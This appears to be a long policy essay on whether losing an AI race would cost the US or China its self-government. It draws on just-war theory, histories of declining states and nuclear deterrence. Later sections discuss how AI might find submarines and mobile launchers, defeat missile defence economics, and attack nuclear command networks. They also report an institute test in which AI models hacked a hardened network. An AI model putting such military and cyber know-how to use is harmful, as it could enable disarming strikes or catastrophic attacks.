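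### Whether the two governments would use a lead differently

Most American advocates would answer that China and the United States are not interchangeable. The reply is fair and need not violate neutrality, because the same rule can give different results when the facts differ. Britain, but not Germany, could claim a supreme emergency in 1940, because the Nazis were planning mass murder and enslavement. The reply works if it is a forecast of how each government would behave, and it has to be tested as a forecast.

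There is evidence about how China's government behaves. In January 2026 Amodei called it autocratic and said that it ran "a high-tech surveillance state", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Aschenbrenner lists the detention of a million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, censorship of text messages, Xi Jinping's indefinite rule and the threat to take Taiwan by force. Yet he says that he does "not know the intentions" of China's leaders, and that even with superintelligence they might leave other countries alone.

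Most of this list concerns people inside China, or people in Taiwan whom Beijing regards as Chinese. It gives Taiwanese and Uyghurs good reason to fear a more powerful Chinese state, and Amodei himself accepts that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would do to Americans. One item does involve conduct abroad, because the police sometimes summon families whose children have attended protests in other countries. A government that does this might well use an overwhelming AI lead to silence its critics in America and punish American politicians who displeased it, which would be a serious attack on self-government. Predicting extermination or slavery would take much more evidence than Aschenbrenner offers.

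The other half of the comparison is what the United States would do to China. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. He expects China to agree because it would have no other option.

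Suppose the countries in Aschenbrenner's plan were swapped, so that China won the race, offered America a share of the benefits, promised not to interfere in its affairs and demanded control over its most powerful technology. Many Americans would see that as the end of their independence and would put little trust in the promise. If so, they can't expect Chinese leaders to see Aschenbrenner's offer as a mild inconvenience. If instead the offer would leave China self-governing, a similar offer from China would leave America self-governing, and coming second would not be the disaster he describes. He can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that American promises are more reliable than Chinese ones.

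Some American proposals would not reassure Beijing. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested an "entente" of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority, share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition, and isolate its worst adversaries until they gave up competing. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his January 2026 essay favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese officials could reasonably read this as a plan to change their government.

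Walzer thinks foreigners should presume that a government fits its people. He therefore disagrees with Americans who would say that the Chinese people have no self-government to lose, so changing their government would liberate them. In his view, a people that produces an authoritarian government is not showing signs of "collective derangement" and does not forfeit its protection against outsiders. He would allow some diplomatic and economic pressure, and he admits that the line is hard to draw. But he rules out foreigners settling a country's constitution, even without an army. He would probably permit helping Chinese citizens get around censorship, but he would not permit an AI campaign that brought down their government and installed a new one.

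The difference between the two governments is therefore large if the danger is mass murder or slavery, but much smaller if the danger is losing self-government. An American lead is less likely than a Chinese one to end in camps, but a victorious America might well insist on deciding how other countries may use AI, and perhaps how they are governed. The six-step argument is about this kind of subordination, so the reply is weak on the point it needs to answer.

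The reply also assumes that the United States would keep the same kind of government after winning. A decisive advantage could last for decades, far longer than any president's term, and Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner's description of robot soldiers who never refuse an order applies to Washington as well as Beijing, because an elected leader who wants to stay in power illegally is restrained partly by the fear that soldiers would refuse. The Decoder reports that Amodei, who also sees this danger, wants an absolute ban on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda in democracies, and worries about military AI leaving too few "fingers on the button". If those safeguards failed, the main reason for preferring an American lead would disappear.

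Even a trustworthy government would have trouble proving that it can be trusted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war becomes especially plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments, but nobody has shown how this would work between governments that distrust each other's AI systems.

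The nearest historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them to overthrow the Soviet government, partly because it had few at first, but this is still some evidence that a democracy with a great military advantage may hold back. Stalin was not reassured, and pushed his scientists to build a Soviet bomb as fast as they could.

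## What happened to states that lost first rank

Nobody can yet check the prediction that losing an AI race would lead to foreign rule. But states have fallen behind their rivals throughout history, and political scientists have counted how many of them lost their independence.

### How states die

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states on a world map of 1816 no longer exist. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, usually through conquest or a long occupation, though she also includes states that merge or break up. In *The Return of Conquest* (2022), she writes that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had roughly a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

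Violent state deaths have almost stopped since 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq held Kuwait for about seven months from August 1990. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths. About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and those whose people resisted the conqueror were more likely to do so.

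In an earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal tested which states were most at risk. Knowt's student notes on the article list 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were about 2.4 times as likely as others to die violently. Each rival might prefer to leave the buffer alone, but neither can trust the other to do so, so both have a reason to seize it first. Japan, for example, annexed Korea in 1910 after fighting both China and Russia over the region. Fazal calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous".

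This is fairly reassuring for a great power in decline. Falling from first place to second does not change a country's location, and the United States has oceans on both sides. Taiwan has much more reason to worry, and Fazal names it as a particular concern.

Fazal's definition of state death does not quite match the loss of self-government. East Germany died in 1990 by her definition, although its people kept their self-government. Hungary did not die in 1956, when the Soviet Union invaded and installed a friendlier government, because it kept its formal independence. The counts therefore leave out most satellite states, which is a serious gap because an AI superpower might well prefer satellites to provinces. According to Knowt's notes, Fazal added the Soviet satellites in one check and her main results held.

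A bigger problem is that the 2004 article relies on the standard list of states, which includes only those that had diplomatic relations with Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013) criticize this rule in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*. It leaves only 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. Butcher and Griffiths now put the number at about 219, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, and colonial conquest destroyed a great many of them. The destroyed states often faced the largest technological gaps, so the standard list omits many of the cases most like the one AI strategists fear.

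Lemke (2025) partly answers this worry in *How States Die* by also counting territories that governed themselves without diplomatic recognition. He still finds no relationship between a state's strength and whether it died. But general strength may be the wrong thing to measure, because a middling state with peaceful neighbours is safer than a strong one facing a much stronger enemy.

### Great powers in decline

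In *Graceful Decline* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent compared 18 cases since 1870 of what they call acute relative decline, in which a great power drops in the economic rankings. Their 2018 book covers 16 cases. They start in 1870 because reliable figures for national output begin around then, according to a review in Defense One (2018).

Most of these countries retrenched. They cut military spending, passed more of the burden to allies and avoided confrontations, according to MacDonald and Parent's Belfer Center policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*. Their book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) finds that rivals generally did not take advantage of countries that were pulling back, and that only countries that retrenched ever recovered their old position. Retrenchment may not have caused these outcomes. A country with a hostile army on its border can hardly cut its own, so the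 countries that retrenched may have been safer to begin with.

The book's case studies give a rough idea of how often declining powers were attacked. They include two British cases (1872 and 1908), two Russian ones (1888 and 1903) and two French ones (1893 and 1924). Japan attacked Russia in 1904, and Germany invaded France in 1914 and again in 1940. So in four of these six cases, all but the British ones, another great power attacked within about 20 years. Only France lost its self-government, for four years after the 1940 invasion. That defeat also brought the sixth and worst loss on the list to some 75,000 Jews deported from France, most of whom the Nazis murdered.

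France's economic rank does not explain the catastrophe of 1940 very well. France and Britain together had at least as many tanks as Germany that May, and they lost because of how the two sides used them. The defeat was so terrible because of the character of the German regime. A weaker France next to a peaceful Germany would not have suffered such harm.

The cases since 1870 offer too little evidence for a general rule about what happens to states that lose first rank. First place among the great powers changed hands only once, when American output overtook Britain's in about 1872, and the two countries shared a language and much of their political tradition.

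Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* covers a longer period and looks much worse. It identifies 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The list comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, and a reviewer for ISSF (2018) calls his warnings about China overdrawn and dangerous. Even if Allison has picked the right cases, a country can fight a war without losing its independence. Germany was the rising power in both world wars, yet it ended up under occupation. The list is better evidence that changes of rank are dangerous for everyone than that the overtaken country comes under foreign rule.

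### Three countries on the list of losses

Statistics can't show how a loss came about, but a close look at a few countries can help. Of the three in the table, only Britain had ever been the leading power worldwide. Japan and China had dominated, or hoped to dominate, their region.

| Loss | Britain after Suez, 1956 | Japan after 1941 | Qing China after 1839 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First rank | Already gone | In East Asia, by military defeat | In East Asia, by military defeats |
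| 2. Relative economic position | Slow decline, with little effect from Suez | Severe for some years, by blockade and bombing | Long decline as other countries industrialized |
| 3. Freedom of action abroad | Yes, by financial pressure | Yes, by embargo and then defeat | Yes, by defeat and treaty |
| 4. Self-government | No | Yes, until 1952, by occupation | Partly, by treaties signed after defeat |
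| 5. A way of life, through forced change | No | Partly, by the occupation's reforms | Slightly, as later treaties protected missionaries |
| 6. Enslavement, expulsion or extermination | No | No, though about three million people died | No |

### Britain at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Much of Western Europe's oil came through the canal, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, soon believed national survival was at stake. He wrote to President Eisenhower on 6 September that Egypt, acting on Russia's behalf, might hold Britain and Western Europe to ransom. He added that it would be "an ignoble end to our long history if we accepted to perish by degrees".

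Britain and France then made a secret plan with Israel. Israel would invade Egypt, and the other two would seize the canal on the pretext of separating the armies. British and French paratroops landed on 5 November.

Britain's weak point was the pound. The country had a current account surplus, so it was earning enough abroad to cover its spending there, but investors expected a devaluation and sold sterling. The Bank of England had to spend its dollars to hold the exchange rate, and by December a forced devaluation was a real threat (International Monetary Fund [IMF], 2001). eoinaldo reports in *A War on Two Fronts* that the reserves fell by $57 million in September, $84 million in October, and $279 million in November. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, asked Washington and the IMF for help, and they turned him down.

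Britain agreed to a ceasefire after two days. In early December it promised to withdraw completely, and the IMF then approved about $1.3 billion of credit. Boughton (2000) notes in *Northwest of Suez* that all four countries that had fought eventually got help from the IMF.

Britain had suffered the third loss, a humiliating one, since it could no longer fight even a small war if Washington objected. The Americans used their financial power to reverse one British foreign policy but did not go on to dictate others. Eden resigned in January 1957, his party replaced him with Macmillan, and voters re-elected the party in 1959. Britain also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. *Down But Not Out* describes how the two governments were soon working together again in the Middle East.

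Eden's forecast was wrong as well. Egypt kept the canal and reopened it in the spring of 1957, and Britain survived. Eden had reasoned that losing the canal would threaten Britain's oil supply, that losing oil would threaten its economy, and that losing its economy would threaten its survival. Each step seemed plausible to an experienced statesman, which is a reason to examine similar arguments about AI closely.

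### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937. In July 1941 its troops also moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan got most of its oil from America, so the embargo would eventually have stopped its navy and much of its industry.

On 6 September 1941 an Imperial Conference, a meeting of the government and military chiefs before the emperor, adopted a policy of "self-existence and self-preservation", according to the Japanese historical archive JACAR. The ministers would decide on war if, by early October, diplomacy had no prospect of meeting Japan's demands (*Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, University of Virginia Law Library).

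Japan could also have got oil by withdrawing its troops from China. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his foreign minister suggested a withdrawal at a meeting of senior ministers on 12 October, but the army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it, as JACAR records. Tojo replaced Konoe as prime minister within a week.

In late November the government told a group of former prime ministers that unless Japan went to war, its "existence as a nation would be threatened", according to ibiblio's *Appendix No 4*. Two of them, Admirals Yonai and Okada, feared that war would cause a sudden collapse in supplies. Yonai warned against risking sudden ruin to escape gradual decline. His warning was a good answer to the thought Eden would have 15 years later, but it did not persuade the leaders who made the decision.

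Tojo believed that a retreat from China would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and then on Korea, and that a country with so few resources could not remain a great power without them. He may have been right, but Manchuria and Korea belonged to other peoples, and the Japanese would still have governed themselves at home without them. Like the German chancellor in 1914, Tojo treated the loss of an empire as if it were the end of the nation. Tokyo's other plans also went well beyond survival. According to a telegram of 14 November, reproduced in ibiblio (1941), if the talks failed Japan would "completely destroy British and American power in China" and take over their customs and mineral rights.

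If Japan had given way, it would have suffered the third loss and probably some of the second. It went to war instead and suffered both anyway, along with the fourth. American forces occupied the country until 1952. Acting on an emergency claim may therefore bring about the loss it predicts.

### Qing China after 1839

The Qing empire is a much stronger example for people who fear falling behind. For centuries China had been the greatest power in East Asia. In 1839 its officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton, and Britain sent a fleet that included steam gunboats. The Chinese had no ships to match them, and in 1842 they signed the Treaty of Nanjing.

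The treaty gave Hong Kong to Britain and opened five ports to British traders. In Article X, the emperor agrees to a "fair and regular Tariff" (USC US-China Institute, *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*). Once the rates were in a treaty, China could not raise them without British consent. An 1843 agreement, the *Supplementary Treaty Signed at the Bogue* ("The World and Japan" Database), added to Britain's privileges, and other countries soon demanded the same.

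MIT Visualizing Cultures identifies three provisions as the core of what the Chinese call the unequal treaties:

- Extraterritoriality exempted foreigners from Chinese law, so a foreigner accused of a crime in Shanghai faced his own consul.
- Most-favoured-nation clauses gave each power any privilege that another managed to extract later.
- Fixed tariffs, which were generally low, kept China from protecting its new industries against imports.

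These provisions took away China's control of its tariffs and of some people on its soil. The Qing court still appointed its officials, taxed its subjects and made war and peace, so China did not die by Fazal's definition. But it regained tariff autonomy only around 1930, and Britain and the United States kept extraterritoriality until 1943. By then China's weakness had led to more defeats and more treaties, including a disastrous war with Japan in 1894–95.

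China had been losing ground to European industry for decades before 1839 without losing any autonomy, so falling behind was not enough by itself. China lost autonomy when Britain attacked, won and imposed terms. Those terms depended on what the victor wanted. Britain wanted trade from China and settled for terms on ports and tariffs, but in India, where it had a similar technical advantage, it annexed the Punjab in 1849.

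Some countries that fell behind were able to repair the damage. Western powers forced similar treaties on Japan in the 1850s, but Japan industrialized, ended extraterritoriality in 1899 and recovered full control of its tariffs in 1911. Japan had about fifty years to catch up, though, and someone who expects an intelligence explosion could fairly reply that a country behind in AI might have less than six months.

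The history also suggests that China has more reason to worry than the United States. Americans have to imagine losing independence to a more advanced power, but Chinese schoolchildren learn about it as their country's "century of humiliation". Officials in Beijing have that example in mind when they hear Americans talk of winning AI decisively.

### Whether the record since 1945 is a good guide

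A supporter of racing could still object that most of the states that lost first rank safely did so recently. Since 1945 nuclear weapons have made it suicidal to conquer a major power, alliances have protected many weaker ones, and most governments have come to regard conquest as illegitimate. Those conditions made it safe for Britain to lose its rank. If AI removed them, Britain's experience would be a poor guide, and a country that fell behind might end up in the Qing court's position.

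Fazal credits the fall in state deaths mainly to the norm against conquest, and partly to nuclear weapons, growing trade and the balance between the two superpowers. Other scholars doubt that the norm did so much. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman finds that attempts to take whole countries became rare but attempts to take parts of them remained common. Today's conquerors tend to seize small, thinly populated and undefended places and hope to avoid a war. Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. Lemke finds, in a chapter of his book, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), that the post-1945 fall in deaths of recognized states disappears once he leaves out the developed world. If the norm protected every state, deaths should have fallen in poorer countries too.

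These findings strengthen the objection. If the norm did less than people thought, nuclear weapons and alliances probably did more, since they mostly protect the richer states, and a new military technology could weaken those protections much faster than it could change people's ideas about conquest. The norm may also be failing for other reasons. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes it as "now crumbling" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons or treaty ally.

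The older cases are less reassuring than the modern ones. Spain and the Dutch Republic had both lost their positions as leading European powers by the early eighteenth century. They stayed independent for several generations, but then Napoleon put one of his brothers on the Spanish throne in 1808 and annexed the Netherlands in 1810. Both countries were free again by 1814, after his armies lost elsewhere. Their decline left them less able to resist Napoleon, though it did not cause his ambitions.

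Suez is weak support for the objection. In 1956 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than Britain and a hold over its currency, and could have demanded much more than a withdrawal from Egypt. It held back because it had no wish to govern Britain and wanted a willing ally against the Soviet Union, not because Britain had nuclear weapons. The United States was less gentle when the Soviet Union declined. *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, in Texas National Security Review, discusses evidence that the United States exploited Soviet weakness to get a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union lost its satellite states and then broke up, but nobody invaded it, and its thousands of nuclear weapons are at least part of the reason.

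Japan and China support the objection much more. Neither had a nuclear deterrent, and no ally rescued either from its enemy. The United States could insist on Japan's unconditional surrender in 1945 because Japan could not make that demand too dangerous, and Britain could send gunboats up the Yangtze because China could not make that too dangerous either. A technology that disarmed a nuclear power would put that country in a similar position, and its self-government would depend on what its rival wanted.

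## Whether an AI lead could subdue a nuclear-armed state

A country has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Striking such a country first would be suicidal, however strong the attacker is. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits the threat of such retaliation with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. The forecast that losing an AI race would bring the United States, China or Russia under foreign rule therefore depends largely on whether AI could eliminate the loser's second strike.

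In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why the ability to launch a second strike protects weak countries. Before 1945, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's population, so the bigger and richer country had a great advantage. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy cities without first winning a battle. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population about 7 per cent the size of America's, and it would be nearly helpless against a determined major power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a great-power ally. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not enabled Washington to make the Kim government stop building its own.

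Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak country can win if it cares more. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and defended a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy pointed out that although the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, Washington has limited leverage over anything Moscow considers vital.

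The threat of a second strike protects self-government better than it protects most other national interests, because few are more vital. It protects lesser interests much less, since nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over export markets or a technical standard. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI could therefore lose its rank, some of its trade and much of its influence abroad, and still govern itself. This protection is morally troubling because it relies on a threat to kill civilians, which Walzer accepts only reluctantly.

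### Submarines and mobile launchers

Lalwani describes three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal on the ground and at sea, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. It would probably need a combination of these, and would have to carry it out within minutes or hours, without ever having tested the whole plan.

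Pimpale (2026) argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make an attack to subdue a nuclear-armed state realistic. He thinks the obstacles have always been cost, not physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build.

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining faint signals from many sonars, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale notes that satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light might detect even a stationary submarine, if the weather is clear and the submarine is within about 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones could then follow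 the submarine. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that if AI systems could reliably locate submarines, a country could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate.

Winter-Levy doubts that systems for tracking submarines will become reliable enough. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier, and most underwater drones cannot stay out for long. A defender can also jam the sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, or keep its boats near home, as Russia and China generally do. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. However, the US has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s its navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow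 gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean.

A simple calculation shows how good the attacker would have to be. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

That leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives, and according to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each boat (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). Even that standard is too low if the country has other weapons. If it also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had the same chance against each, at least one launcher would survive about 10 per cent of the time.

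Independence is a reasonable assumption if the attacker misses boats for unrelated reasons, such as a storm in one place and a broken sonar in another. It fails if a single discovery could expose every submarine at once. A new sensor, for example, might have a 95 per cent chance of revealing all of them and a 5 per cent chance of revealing none. Each boat's odds would be the same as before, but the attacker's chance of destroying all ten would rise from 60 to 95 per cent. Failure would be much worse for the attacker, though, because all ten boats would survive. The attacker could test the sensor on its own submarines, but it could not rule out an enemy countermeasure.

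Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and AI seems better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and an attacker could use photographs of the parades to train a system to recognize them. The system wouldn't have to locate each truck exactly, because an attacker could bombard the area around it with nuclear weapons, and a smaller area would take fewer warheads.

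The defender can take simple measures such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, hiding the real ones in tunnels and moving them at night or under cloud. Radar satellites work through darkness and cloud, as Pimpale points out, but the dummies and tunnels would still be a problem for the attacker. The defender can also use AI to deceive the attacker. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine" that makes weapons harder to find.

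### The price of missile defence

An attacker that failed to destroy a few missiles before launch could try to shoot them down in flight. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in roughly half an hour. It can also release decoys that cost far less than the interceptors used against them. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

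Pimpale thinks AI could reverse these economics. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win. A leader might then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, an idea the United States dropped after the 1980s because of its cost.

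The illustration assumes a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold one. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, which would remove the missile's cost advantage without reversing it. This might be enough for a much richer country. His evidence for even a tenfold fall is mixed. He finds that research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper, since a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

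Even a perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate country might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Doing so would make accidents and theft more likely, but the possibility shows how much the country leading in AI would have to prevent.

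### Command systems and the 2026 cyber result

A state cannot launch its missiles if nobody can send the order. The American system for detecting attacks and sending orders has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most likely way for AI to weaken such a system, and the hardest to assess. Even Pimpale considers it unlikely that an attacker could take over a rival's warning system outright. He expects attempts to confuse or slow it, combined with submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories that could arrive in about ten minutes.

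The best recent evidence about AI and hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. Both models did original security research, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

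The test shows that AI can now break into a well-protected company cheaply and without human help, and that this ability emerged within months. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear command systems. The models faced no active defenders, their safeguards were switched off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Nuclear networks are monitored by people, and many parts are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the outside world. An attacker would have to enter several very different systems, stay hidden for weeks or months, and then disable them all at the right moment. Unlike the institute, which could run its test repeatedly, an attacker cannot rehearse on the real target, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

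Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and some protections don't depend on software. Fearon suggests printed tables of random codes, which give even a superintelligent codebreaker no pattern to find if each code is used only once. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders were dead. A successful attack on the command system might therefore only delay retaliation.

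### How sure a leader would have to be

An attacker may not need to be certain of destroying every enemy nuclear weapon, because it could gain something from destroying most of them. Many academic theorists think it would gain little, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. A government that expected to lose only two might take greater risks in a crisis, and its rival might back down. Winter-Levy says technology can't settle how much damage is unacceptable, because that is a political question.

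Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. They would still have to trust that an AI system had located every weapon. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president might reasonably wonder whether the system had mistaken decoys for launchers, and could find out only by attacking.

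A calculated attack may be less likely than a panicked one. Rendall and colleagues warn that mistaken fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Precautions against such a strike can also be dangerous. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that expects to lose its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire.

Most of these precautions do not require the weaker country to have equally good AI, though. A nuclear power can build decoys, add submarines and isolate its command networks without cutting short any tests of its AI systems. A leader who claims an emergency exemption is supposed to have looked honestly for alternatives, so he would have to explain why these would fail. Pimpale argues that a country with a large AI lead could counter each new submarine or silo for less than it cost to build, but that lead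 would have to last for years.

### How large AI leads are, and how fast they grow

The leads that outsiders can measure are a few months long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. He counted the days since a closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its developer released the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

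Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. This gap changes quickly and depends on the test. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi was behind only one closed model on another index.

The gap is wider in hacking, a skill that matters more for command systems. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated the lag for Epoch AI in October, when the leading open-weight model was China's GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures compare public models, and laboratories in either country may have better unreleased ones.

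China is much further behind in computing power. Since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A country with seven times the chips can run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model. If AI comes to do most weapons research, the number of copies could matter as much as their quality.

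The evidence on whether leads will grow is less clear. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence from the public. If progress does run twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

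Google DeepMind reported no such acceleration. In its October account, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Google DeepMind's measure of its own progress had risen at a steady rate. But in November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies measure different things, so both accounts may be right. Neither shows whether Chinese laboratories are also speeding up, which would keep the gap from widening in months.

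A lead of a few months is short compared with the time it takes to build weapons. The United States expects to launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation in 2028. A rival would see a fleet of satellites or interceptors going up and could start work on countermeasures. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. He worries most that an AI system might suddenly become much better at finding launchers in images a country already has, because this would require no construction and nobody outside would know.

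### Whether anyone could get far enough ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Capability may grow in small steps, none of them decisive. To overpower a rival, a country might need to reach level 30 while the rival was still at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that, at some level of capability, a lead of one level is enough.

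They think a gap that large would be difficult to open. Catching up is often easier than leading, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's answers. A follower can also resort to theft. They place AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can keep out the best-resourced states. A country that expected subjugation would also have strong reasons to sabotage its rival's data centres, or even bomb them. Even a leader that avoided all this would need factories to turn its better software into large numbers of drones and other weapons.

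The best reply relies on an intelligence explosion and the gap in chips between the United States and its rivals. A spy who steals a model gets the software but not the computers to run it. If the United States can run many more copies, and each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, it may pull away even from a rival that steals every model. Sabotage may come too late, because the leader already has the AI it needs by the time its lead alarms rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might also help make companies much harder to steal from.

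They answer that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no government would have a decisive advantage. A rival might still be lucky and succeed, but this answer considerably weakens the case for an exemption, because the prospect of an intelligence explosion, which makes second place most frightening, also makes racing most dangerous.

Fearon makes a related argument against people who think AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If they were right, no country could defend itself against such an AI, and no citizens could safely trust their own government with it. He thinks the only rational policy would then be to stop everyone from building it, by force if necessary, and that racing to build it would make little sense.

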